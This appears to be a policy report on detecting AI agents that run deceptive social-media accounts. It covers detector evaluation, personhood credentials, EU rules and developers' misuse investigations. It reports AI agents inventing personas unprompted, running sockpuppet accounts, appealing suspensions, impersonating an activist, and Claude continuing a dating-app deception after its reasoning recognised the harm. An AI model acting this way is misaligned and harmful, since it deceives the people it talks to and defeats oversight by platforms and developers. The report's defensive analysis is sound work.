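Even a careful researcher can't collect a representative set of fake accounts. Cresci and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many undiscovered networks a platform contains, or how many members of the known ones have escaped notice. Known examples of bots that post machine-written text were once extremely scarce. Before the fox8 botnet was discovered in 2023, several studies relied on a set of 23 Twitter accounts that had disclosed they were bots, according to *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*.

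Testing a detector only on confirmed cases can make its recall look better than it is. Suppose a platform has 10,000 agent-run accounts and has already caught 4,000. A new detector recognises 90 per cent of those, but only 20 per cent of the other 6,000. A test on the confirmed cases would give a recall of 90 per cent. The detector would catch 3,600 accounts from the first group and 1,200 from the second, so its true recall would be 48 per cent.

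Reviewing a random sample of accounts avoids this bias, but it takes a lot of work. If agents run 0.1 per cent of accounts, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten of them, and the reviewers would still have to recognise them. Hays and colleagues also cite evidence that people are more likely to call an account a bot if they disagree with its opinions.

### A more realistic test

A platform can learn more from a test that resembles the conditions in which it will use the detector. It should train the detector on accounts from before a certain date and test it on later ones. If it splits the accounts at random, the detector can learn about one month's fakes from other fakes of the same month, which it could never do in live use. Cresci and colleagues warn that the accounts in a published collection are often several years older than the collection. They also recommend using only information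 available when the detector has to decide. For example, the detector must not use an account's later suspension as a feature.

The tester should also keep whole operations out of the training data. If 1,000 fake accounts come from ten operations, a random split will probably put some accounts from every operation in both the training and test sets. Training on nine operations and testing on the tenth shows whether the detector can find a new one. The tester can do this ten times, holding out a different operation each time, and report the worst result as well as the average, since an average can hide an operation that the detector missed completely. With AI agents, it makes sense to hold out whole models and browser tools too, because detectors can learn patterns specific to either.

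Testing a detector on another platform shows how much of what it learned is specific to the original site's users and design. If its performance drops sharply, it may still be useful on the original site, but other platforms shouldn't use it unchanged. *Social Bots* (2023), a guide that generally recommends Botometer, says the most accurate approach for unfamiliar accounts is to label a new batch of bots and people in the setting where the detector will run.

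The test should include the honest accounts that are easiest to mistake for agents, especially those of very active users. Gallwitz and Kreil describe a study of tweets about masks in which researchers checked 500 users by hand and found no bots. Botometer had flagged 29 of these users, many of whom tweeted a lot. The test should also include newcomers, people writing in a second language and people who draft with AI, and measure the false positive rate separately for each group.

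These groups need to be large. If a detector wrongly flags none of n honest accounts, its actual false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. For 3,000 accounts, that is 0.1 per cent, which would mean 990 wrong flags in the opening example.

Finally, the tester should run agents built on current models and give them various tasks, some honest and some deceptive. The tester then knows for certain which accounts are agent-run and what each agent was told to do. The Zurich researchers deceived the public on Reddit, but the tester can avoid this by keeping the agents in a closed area where they deal only with volunteers.

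### What simulated accounts can show

Simulations are cheaper and involve no unsuspecting users, but the accounts in them may not behave like real ones. In *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?* (2025), Ng and Carley of Carnegie Mellon University generated 45,745 accounts and 77,037 posts about an imaginary song contest, using OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-mini model to write the posts. They compared the simulated data with earlier measurements from about 200 million X users, both bots and people.

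| Average per post | Simulated bots | Real bots | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Positive words | 0.003 | 2.88 | 3.10 |
| Negative words | 0.01 | 1.56 | 1.59 |
| Hashtags | 1.93 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

On all four measures, real bots were much closer to people than to the simulated bots. The patterns of contact also differed, but a fixed rule decided who interacted with whom, so we can learn little from this about how agents choose their contacts. An existing bot detector gave the simulated accounts an average score of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores varied widely, with some accounts rated more like bots and others more like people.

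A detector trained on this simulation could score very well by looking for emotionless posts full of hashtags, and then fail on real accounts. Conversely, a detector that misses simulated bots might catch real ones. Ng and Carley narrowed the gap by changing the model's instructions, which raised the average number of negative words from 0.01 to as much as 0.58, still well short of the real figure. They tested only one model, and a newer one might write more like a person.

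*Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) also found consistent differences between real and generated posts on X. Models trained further for the task wrote more like people than models given only instructions. A detector's score in a simulation therefore depends partly on how the researchers built the fake accounts. BotSim and the simulated part of *TeleTwin* are useful for comparing detectors under the same conditions, but their percentages are not forecasts of performance on a live platform.

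### Matching the response to the evidence

A platform doesn't have to choose between suspending an account and ignoring it. It can take milder measures on weaker evidence.

| Response | Effect on a deceptive agent | Cost to an honest user | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit reach, for example by not recommending the account's posts | Fewer people see its posts, but private approaches continue | A smaller audience, perhaps without knowing why | Several weak signals |
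| Slow the account, for example by capping messages to strangers | Less contact with targets, and more time for them to check a request | Delay | Several weak signals |
| Ask for proof that a person holds the account | The agent has to fail, give up or spend something to pass | Effort and some loss of privacy; a few people can't comply | A flag from a well-tested detector |
| Send the case to a reviewer | A person examines the account's whole record | Delay, and a stranger looking through the account | Serious but conflicting evidence |
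| Suspend | The account stops, though the agent may open another | Loss of contacts, work or income | Strong evidence, preferably of the deception itself |

The right threshold depends on the harm that each response does when it is wrong. Let p be the probability that an account is deceptive, B the benefit of acting against a deceptive account and C the harm of acting against an honest one. Acting does more good than harm, on average, if

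pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (B + C).

If suspending an honest account does nine times as much harm as suspending a fake does good, the platform should suspend an account only when the probability that it is fake is above 90 per cent. If slowing an honest account does a fifth as much harm as slowing a fake does good, the threshold for slowing is 17 per cent. The detector in the opening example has a precision of 31 per cent, so a flag from it would justify slowing the account but not suspending it.

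People will disagree about B and C, and both vary from case to case. Xiong and colleagues describe a general trade-off between missed fakes, which allow harm to spread, and false alarms, which erode users' trust. Limiting reach works well against propaganda but would hardly have affected miraholt31. Delaying its code change for a day would have given other people more time to inspect the change. A platform can also remove malware immediately, without deciding who or what posted it.

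Asking for proof can greatly improve precision. Suppose the platform challenges all 28,800 flagged accounts, and 5 per cent of the honest users and 80 per cent of the agents fail. That leaves 990 honest accounts and 7,200 agent-run ones, so precision rises from 31 to 88 per cent. However, 1,800 agents pass, so overall recall falls from 90 to 72 per cent. At ten minutes per account, reviewing the 8,190 accounts that fail would take 1,365 hours, compared with 4,800 hours for reviewing every flagged account.

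### Combining signals without counting them twice

The challenge helped because it added new evidence. The strength of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, the share of agent-run accounts that show it divided by the share of honest accounts that do. A flag from the detector in the opening example has a ratio of 90 / 2, or 45. Before the flag, the odds that an account was agent-run were 1 to 99. Multiplying by 45 gives odds of 45 to 99, or a probability of 31 per cent, the same as before.

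If a second signal is independent of the first, the platform can multiply the odds by its ratio too. A signal ten times as common among agents as among real people would raise the odds to 450 to 99, a probability of 82 per cent.

Treating signals with a common cause as independent can overstate the evidence that an account is agent-run. Suppose that 60 per cent of agents but only 3 per cent of honest users connect from a data centre, a ratio of 20, and that the same shares have a browser with an odd screen size. If the signals were independent, the combined ratio would be 400, and an account that showed both would have an 80 per cent chance of being agent-run. But if both signals come from renting a machine in the cloud, every account with one may also have the other. In that case the second signal adds nothing, so the ratio remains 20 and the probability is only 17 per cent.

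The correct ratio for the second signal is based only on accounts that already show the first. It is the second signal's frequency among the agent-run accounts in that group, divided by its frequency among the honest ones. In this example, both frequencies are 100 per cent, so the ratio is 1. A platform can measure such overlaps in labelled data or train one model on all the signals together. If it has too few labelled accounts for either, it can group signals by their likely cause and count only the strongest in each group.

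Cresci and colleagues suggest running several models on the same accounts, but two models trained on the same faulty labels may agree because they make the same mistakes. A human reviewer's opinion isn't independent either if they see the detector's score first. Different kinds of evidence, such as a shared device and a false claim to be two strangers, support each other better than two measures of writing style.

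### Appeals

Some honest users will still lose their accounts, so a platform needs a way to correct its mistakes. The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but small platforms to let users challenge a suspension, and bars them from deciding these complaints by automated means alone. A suspended user needs to know enough about the reason to respond to it, but listing every signal would help operators avoid detection. For example, a platform could tell the user that several supposedly unrelated accounts appear to share an operator, without explaining exactly how it linked them.

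Agents can appeal too. One in AISI's test did so when GitHub suspended its account. A reviewer should therefore look for new evidence and give little weight to how sincere the appeal sounds. It also helps if the reviewer didn't make the original decision. People who can't provide one kind of proof need another way to show that their account is genuine.

Successful appeals reveal some wrongful suspensions, but not how many there are in total. Suppose a platform suspends 10,000 accounts, 1,000 of their holders appeal and 600 win. If the reviewers judged every appeal correctly, at least 6 per cent of the suspensions were wrong. The true share could be as high as 96 per cent, because the 9,000 holders who didn't appeal might all be honest people who gave up. The platform can narrow this range by reviewing a random sample of the suspensions that weren't appealed.

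### Outside researchers' access to data

Outsiders can check a platform's error rates only if they can see its data, and getting that data became harder just as language models made fake accounts cheaper. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X, formerly Twitter, ended researchers' free access to its data in 2023 and that Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024.

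Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data. These are services with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that about 25 services had this status by September 2026 and calls the access rule "helpful, but not a perfect solution". Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August, classing ChatGPT as a search engine. Article 40 doesn't cover smaller forums and code-hosting sites, where agents can also deceive people.

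X has not yet made all the changes the Commission expects. On 16 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its duties on transparency and researchers' access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026). That period ends in mid-January 2027.

The data researchers will receive is also in dispute. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the more detailed rules adopted under it define "data". Platforms interpret the word narrowly, to mean anonymised totals and datasets they have defined in advance. Such data might show how many accounts a platform suspended each month, but a researcher couldn't use them to check whether any particular suspension was right.

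Testing a detector requires records of individual accounts, including honest ones, along with the platform's verdicts and the results of appeals. Device and connection data would help, but they could identify dissidents and other people who rely on pseudonyms. A platform could reduce that risk by letting approved researchers run their tests on its secure computers and take away only the error rates.

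## Proving that an account holder is a person

How well a platform can confirm that an account holder is a person depends on the proof it accepts. A phone number, a passport and a digital credential each establish different things, and an AI agent that can't supply one may easily supply another.

### What "verified" can mean

A "verified" label can mean that the account holder is a person, that they hold only one account, that they are the individual named on it, or that they are operating it now. A minister who receives a message under Susie Wiles's name needs to know that she sent it. A forum that counts votes needs to know that nobody votes twice, but not who the voters are. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, mostly wants to know whether there is "actually a human using Reddit right now", according to Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*.

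| Check | A person? | Only one account? | The named person? | Acting now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Weak evidence, since software can use a virtual number | No, people can get several | No | Shows only that someone or something can receive a code |
| Identity document with a face scan | Yes, unless the document or face is fake | Yes, if the platform looks for repeats | Yes, if both are genuine | Only during the scan |
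| Vouching by existing members | Depends on the members | Depends on the members | Only if they check names | No |
| Personhood credential | Yes, at enrolment | Limits each person to a few | No, by design | No, someone else may have the device |

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out that one person can easily collect several phone numbers, email addresses and even hardware security keys, so these don't show that two accounts belong to different people. X still requires a unique phone number from anyone who writes its Community Notes, partly to limit sockpuppets. Elon Musk gave bots as one reason for introducing paid subscriptions, but a payment establishes none of the four claims.

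An identity document with a face scan can establish most of them, but it reveals far more to the platform than whether the user is a person. This check has also become less reliable. Adler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AI tools could already produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a supposed driving licence. Even the paid American services that check licences against official records did not compare the photographs.

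In a vouching system, existing members confirm that a newcomer exists and hasn't already joined under another name. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) gives BrightID and Proof of Humanity as examples. Vouching helps people who have no official documents, but it is only as reliable as the members who vouch, as Lena Brandt's vouching for miraholt31 shows. Members who know a newcomer only through messages could also be deceived, as most volunteers were in the week-long WhatsApp trial.

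### How a personhood credential works

A *personhood credential* is a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, made without revealing who they are. Adler and colleagues, who came from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations, describe how it would work:

1. A person applies to an issuer, such as a government office. The issuer checks that they are real, using evidence that required their physical presence at some point, such as an appointment or a passport.
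2. The issuer checks that it hasn't already given them a credential, then issues one for them to store on their phone. It keeps as little information about them as possible.
3. When the person signs up for a service, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. Cryptographers call this a *zero-knowledge proof*.
4. The phone gives the service a pseudonym that it uses nowhere else. If the person tries to sign up again, the service can recognise the pseudonym and refuse. Other services receive different pseudonyms and can't link them, even if they and the issuer pool their records.
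5. The credential expires after a time, or the issuer asks the holder to confirm that they still control it, so a stolen credential soon loses its value.

There are several ways to create the pseudonyms. In one common design, the phone holds a secret number s and calculates

p = H(s, service name),

where p is the pseudonym and H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The same secret always produces the same pseudonym for one service and an unrelated one for another. The phone then proves that the issuer approved s and that p came from it, without revealing s. The issuer must approve the secret in a concealed form, because an issuer that knew s could calculate the holder's pseudonym on every service.

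Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, each of which gives a person at most one credential. A single issuer would have too much power, and unlimited credentials would let one person pose as many. If a platform accepted five issuers and allowed three accounts per credential, one person could hold 15 verified accounts, and a campaign using 1,000 such accounts would need at least 67 people to enrol.

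That limit would hinder a troll farm much more than the agent in AISI's test, which needed only two accounts for its argument on GitHub. The agent couldn't have attended an enrolment appointment, but one borrowed credential would have been enough. The design also depends on cryptography that AI can't break, so issuers must be able to replace any algorithm that turns out to be weak.

### What platforms have introduced

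Reddit announced checks on suspicious accounts in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* reports that the checks apply only when an account shows signs of automation, such as posting too fast. Reddit prefers passkeys, which let people log in by unlocking their device, for instance with a fingerprint. It concedes that a passkey proves only that "a human probably did something", and one person can have many passkeys. It regards government ID as the worst option but uses it where the law requires, as in the UK and Australia.

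Reddit accounts that fail a check for humanness may face restrictions, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Reddit already removes about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026). In October the company also announced that people would have to log in to read the site, partly to reduce automated traffic (Slashdot, *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In*, 2026), although a login alone doesn't show that the reader is a person.

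The largest test of biometric proof is World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its device, the Orb, photographs a person's face and irises to check that they are human and haven't enrolled before. World hoped to enrol a billion people after its launch in 2023. By April 2026 it had enrolled almost 18 million, less than 2 per cent of that goal, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026). Tinder users who have visited an Orb can display a badge on their dating profile. Dina (2026) reports in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* that World raised 52 million dollars in July to expand on Tinder, Zoom and Docusign. Its app is available in more than 150 countries, but users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human, according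 to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*.

World's product for Zoom became generally available to corporate customers in October. It compares the face the Orb recorded with a live selfie and with frames from the video call, and shows a "Human" badge if all three match (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). The badge lasts 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend that to 30 days, so the badge is weaker evidence of who is using the account on a later call. The face match also doesn't establish the person's name, so a real person who joined under a finance director's name could presumably earn the badge with their own face. Two of the product's launch partners, or their cryptocurrency arms, had bought World's tokens, so their interest isn't independent evidence that the product works.

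### Objections to personhood credentials

Any compulsory credential will exclude some people. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document. They suggest offering other ways to get a credential and keeping a service's basic functions open to everyone. If someone declines a credential, other users could still dismiss their posts as the work of bots. *Clear Human Web* (2026), which proposes a scheme based on state-issued digital identities, concedes that even an ideal version would exclude anyone without such an identity or a suitable device. Governments and platforms decide whom to accept, even if better technology adds ways to enrol.

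Cryptography is more useful against surveillance, because it can stop issuers and services from using the credential to track someone across websites. It can't prevent tracking through browser fingerprints, or stop a dishonest site from asking for a passport photo to "renew" a credential. Enrolment can also be intrusive. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning people in 2024, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". In 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete the biometric data it had collected there, and the Philippine regulator issued a cease-and-desist order. Both found that offering people cryptocurrency tokens had undermined their consent. World replies that it stores the images on users' own phones and publishes its code, which addresses where the images go but not whether people consented freely.

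Issuers may also abuse their position. A government could deny credentials to dissidents, or an issuer could create false ones for its own use. In *Clear Human Web*'s scheme, a state that revoked a person's digital identity would cut off their supply of new tokens. Several issuers would make people less dependent on any one, but each additional issuer gives every person another credential. Independent audits can help find false credentials, but no zero-knowledge proof can show that an issuer enrolled only real people.

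People may sell or rent their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever one credential can verify unlimited accounts. They propose limits on accounts per credential, expiry dates and repeated checks. With a limit, an operator whose rented account is suspended can't keep opening new ones with the same credential. These measures make deception more expensive but don't prevent it, and renting may still be cheap. *Clear Human Web* cites research by Mehta on a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud, at a median of 25 dollars. If renting a credential cost that much, credentials for the 67 people in the earlier example would cost 1,675 dollars.

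No credential can stop a real person from handing a verified account to an agent. The credential remains valid because the person passed the check honestly. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who lets an agent run a romance scam from their one verified dating profile. They reply that one profile can do less damage than hundreds, and that the service can ban the person behind it. This helps against mass fraud but does little to protect the target of a single convincing profile. More frequent face scans would help only partly, because the person could pass each scan and let the agent write the messages. A service that bans such delegation still has to look for signs of it, such as an account that is active at all hours, and judging an account by its behaviour is uncertain.

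### Agents that declare themselves

Honest operators can tell platforms which accounts are agents. On Reddit, the profiles of permitted automated accounts have carried an "[App]" label since 31 March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Readers can see from the label that they are talking to an automated account, but only on Reddit.

A *signed web request* includes its own identification. The agent's operator keeps a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. The agent's software uses the private key to sign each request, and the website checks the signature against the public key. An impostor without the private key can't produce a valid signature. The website learns which key signed the request, but it still needs a way to find out who owns the key and whether the owner is trustworthy.

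*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a public registry of AI agents, which doesn't yet exist. Anyone dealing with an agent could check its signed credential and trace its owner, much as a bank looks up a company before lending to it. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that one operator could still register many agents that appear independent. An iris scan can limit each human to one identity, but an agent has no body to scan and is very easy to copy.

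Other designs avoid revealing the owner. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft internet standard, describes a system in which an organisation called an anchor endorses bots, for example those whose operators have agreed to behave well. A website can confirm that the anchor endorsed a visiting bot without learning which bot it is. This protects the operator's privacy but makes it harder for the website to block only the bot that caused trouble.

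Cloudflare and the makers of Firefox, Chrome and Edge are developing a related system for people, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), according to Tarre (2026) in *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard*. A site that already knows a user well gives their browser anonymous tokens, which the browser can show to other sites as evidence that a human is involved. CyberInsider explains that websites could limit a visitor's activity without identifying them. Mozilla's *PACT* explains that people who use private browsing or a VPN, which hides their network address, often face the same blocks and CAPTCHAs as bots, and that the system is meant to solve this problem.

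A person can also vouch for an agent. Adler and colleagues suggest that a credential holder could authorise an agent and lose that ability if the agent misbehaves. World has started offering a form of AI agent verification, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026).

### Why silence reveals so little

Declarations by honest agents help a platform find the deceptive ones. Suppose a platform has 980,000 human users, 10,000 honest agents and 10,000 deceptive ones, and its detector flags 90 per cent of all agents and 2 per cent of people. The detector flags 9,000 deceptive agents, 9,000 honest agents and 19,600 people, so 24 per cent of the flagged accounts are deceptive agents. If every honest agent declares itself and the platform sets those accounts aside, the figure rises to 31 per cent.

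Without the detector, we would learn very little about the remaining accounts from the declarations. Deceptive agents make up 1 per cent of all accounts and 1.01 per cent of those left once the honest agents have declared themselves.

Adler and colleagues argue that people may come to distrust agents that don't prove they have a trustworthy owner, since an agent with such an owner has good reason to prove it. This works for an agent that admits it is an agent but won't identify its owner. An agent posing as a person, however, is hidden among the 980,000 people who have no agent to declare. Its lack of proof would be suspicious only if nearly all of those people had proved that they were human. The credential would then be close to compulsory, which would raise the objection about exclusion again.

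### What the iLands reports establish

iLands is a platform where people create AI agents that are supposed to earn their keep. Its founder, Kaixin Tang, wrote in a statement reproduced by Smith (2026) that it had more than 27,000 agents in September. Each started with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, the platform's unit for computing costs, and spent about 230 a day on average. At that rate, a new agent that earned nothing would run out after 13 to 43 days.

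Many agents looked for work by email. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) reports that its writer received about six messages in two days. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Jeff Sebo, who studies AI consciousness at New York University, counted roughly 40 in a week, most of them asking for money or offering paid work. Tang apologised, said a review had found no "platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails, and added an unsubscribe link. Some of the agents said they were AI, so recipients could tell who had sent the messages. This didn't reduce the number of emails, since each agent could send a polite one regardless of how many others already had.

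These September reports concern email and don't show agents registering on social networks. The best evidence about social networks comes from iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network*, which reported 77,508 active agents on 23 October. It counted 5,210 agents that had posted, interacted or updated a profile on X at least once. They did this through "connected" accounts, so people may have opened and linked them. The company's figures support the claim that thousands of agents have used X, but not that they signed up by themselves.

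They also don't show how many of those X accounts disclose that an AI runs them. The iLands website describes Kristie Hart as an ex-gymnast who turned to computing and won a $105 contract. Visitors to iLands can see that she is one of its agents, but on a site without that context, the same biography could pass for a real woman's.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act turns some of these voluntary declarations into legal duties. It distinguishes *providers*, who develop AI systems and put them on the market or into use, from *deployers*, who use them for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

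| Duty | Who must comply | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI | Providers | It is already obvious |
| Mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect | Providers | The AI only helps with routine editing |
| Disclose deepfakes | Deployers | Art and satire need only a less intrusive notice |
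| Disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployers | A person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |

Some law-enforcement uses are also exempt. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July, postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month. It also gave providers of generative systems already on the market a few extra months to add the machine-readable marks, but it did not postpone the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

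That duty covers private conversations as well as public posts, including the messages that platforms find hardest to see. But it falls on the system's provider and doesn't require a platform to find undeclared agents. A hobbyist who runs an agent for personal reasons may not count as a deployer. Someone who builds an agent from an open-weight model to deceive people may count as a provider, but is unlikely to add the disclosure. Authorities could penalise that person only after tracing the account to them.

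## What model developers can see and report

The company that serves the model may hold the records needed to trace a deceptive account. When people use a model through its developer's own service, every instruction and reply passes through the developer's computers, often before the fake account exists.

### Before the first post

An operator planning a campaign may ask a model to invent several people, write their biographies and draft their posts. If the model runs as an agent, it also issues *tool calls*, which are commands to other software, for example to open a sign-up page and fill in the form. The results go back to the model, so the developer can see both the command and its outcome even when the browser runs on the operator's own computer. The developer can also see messages that an agent sends through an encrypted app, which the platform can't read, because the model wrote them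 on the developer's servers.

The developer also has ordinary customer data, such as email addresses, payment details, IP addresses and usage volume. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce false political news. A program requested the material in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. Developers can use patterns like this to link accounts that have different names and payment cards.

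| Stage | What the model's developer may see | What the social platform may see |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Requests for personas, lists of targets, internal reports | Nothing |
| Registration | An agent's tool calls, or requests for code that automates logins | The form, IP address and device |
| Posting | Drafts and the instructions behind them | The posts, their timing and similar posts from other accounts |
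| Response | Only replies that someone passes to the model, and whatever is public | Views, replies and complaints |

A request to invent a person is weak evidence of deception, because novelists, game designers and software testers make such requests too. If only a few of these requests are for deceptive accounts, most of the users flagged by even an accurate filter will be honest. Developers therefore look for patterns across many conversations. In *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it combines classifiers, which check prompts and replies, with tools that summarise large numbers of conversations for its investigators.

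A filter that checked only users' requests would have missed the Lena Brandt persona, because nobody asked Mythos 5 to invent her. To catch an agent that deceives without being asked to, the developer also has to examine the model's plans and tool calls.

### The "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes one such investigation in detail. The company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote in Simplified Chinese and asked for short comments and images to post while posing as Americans. Most of the English content claimed that AI data centres were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. For example, the users requested comic strips about a power grid operator's auction prices, based on a real story in a regional newspaper.

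They also asked the model for Chinese-language insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li, but it refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks. In other requests, they posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, who wanted a former Chinese police officer to talk about American policy failures.

In some requests, the team asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social networks. The team also had ChatGPT edit its work reports. One report discussed how to build believable personas on Facebook and keep the accounts running, planning that Facebook would not have seen from the resulting accounts.

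OpenAI matched the requests to public activity by finding the generated comments and images on X, where accounts it considered likely to be inauthentic had posted them with links to genuine news stories and hashtags such as #capacityauction. Finding the same text and image in both places is much stronger evidence than a similar style, although an unconnected user could have copied a post. OpenAI doesn't explain how it searched or say how many ChatGPT accounts, X accounts or posts were involved.

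OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. It didn't rate the campaign on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far an influence operation spreads. It rated a second China-origin campaign in the same report, "Tech and Tariffs", as Category One, the lowest.

OpenAI says the "Data Center Bandwagon" accounts "likely originated in China" and thinks their users probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. The users' language and VPN use fit this explanation but don't prove it, since people in many countries write Simplified Chinese. The users also uploaded a document setting out their objectives and strategy, which is probably better evidence, but outsiders can't examine it. OpenAI depends on the data centres that the campaign criticised, which is a reason to want independent confirmation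 but not to dismiss the findings.

OpenAI had to look beyond its own records to link the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. None of those accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so investigators relied on public activity. The accounts had reposted the campaign's content, and some of them and some of the campaign's accounts had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. X had apparently suspended, without prompting from OpenAI, the accounts that quoted that post, which gives the link some outside support.

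### When the model plays a small part

Two months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a campaign in which most of the deception took place outside ChatGPT. The users posted on five platforms to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. They used ChatGPT to write these posts, reply to real people on Substack and design logos for Telegram channels.

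The posts led investigators to the institute's website, which OpenAI's models had not written. Of the 36 articles they sampled, 34 were copied from other publications, some under the wrong names. The site attributed one article on migration to an Australian food scientist and used her real photograph. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that researchers said the institute had falsely claimed they were affiliated with it.

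OpenAI was more confident about the campaign's origin this time, calling it "very likely" Russian. It put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three, meaning the campaign used several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences. The campaign's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but most of its social media posts got few views. OpenAI couldn't determine how the Russian users were connected to several people in Israel who may also have represented the institute.

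The users had told ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian, but they wrote their prompts in Russian. Developers can see the original prompts, while a platform may receive only fluent English. This gives developers an advantage as other clues disappear. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) warns that AI removes many of the behavioural traces that investigators use to identify an operator.

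In October, OpenAI reported a Russian operation in Latin America that it rated Category Five, the highest rating it had given to an operation it disrupted. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them create campaign content with its models. They ran a research centre through a fabricated person called Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that the centre's local employees apparently did its research in good faith, unaware of the Russian connection. Because those employees wrote much of what the centre published, a detector for AI-written text would have missed much of the operation. The internal reports exposed it, but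 they may overstate its success because staff have reason to exaggerate to a superior.

### When the model chooses the actions

In the OpenAI cases, people appear to have directed the campaigns and asked the model for help. The service that Anthropic described in April 2025 gave Claude more control. Its commercial operator ran more than 100 accounts on Twitter and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude wrote the comments and also decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, based on the client's political aims.

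Each of those decisions would look like an ordinary click to a platform, but the developer could see the reason for it and the persona Claude was playing. The fake accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, though none of their content went viral. Anthropic thought the political messages were consistent with a state-backed campaign but didn't confirm who was behind them.

By 2026 operators had built larger systems. Anthropic banned an account that had used Claude to build and run a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics through about 1,000 fake accounts on X. Anthropic traced the platform to an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. In another case, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement used an AI agent to impersonate a real activist on Telegram. The agent read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations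 with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise AI was involved.

The hardest case to recognise from its content was a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 personas in conversations with at least 25,000 people. The apps advertised their service as fully human. They also used gig workers, about one for every three AI personas, to make video calls and follow users on social media.

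Anthropic found that the instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and that no single exchange revealed the deception. A filter that checked one conversation at a time would therefore have found little. In a few sampled exchanges, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but Claude stayed in character. Access patterns were more useful than individual conversations, because most of the studio's accounts came through networks that resell Claude to people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

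### What developers miss

A developer sees only the part of an operation that uses its own service. The dating studio used another company's model to suggest replies for the gig workers and a third model to edit images. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already reported that the operators the company banned were increasingly using several models.

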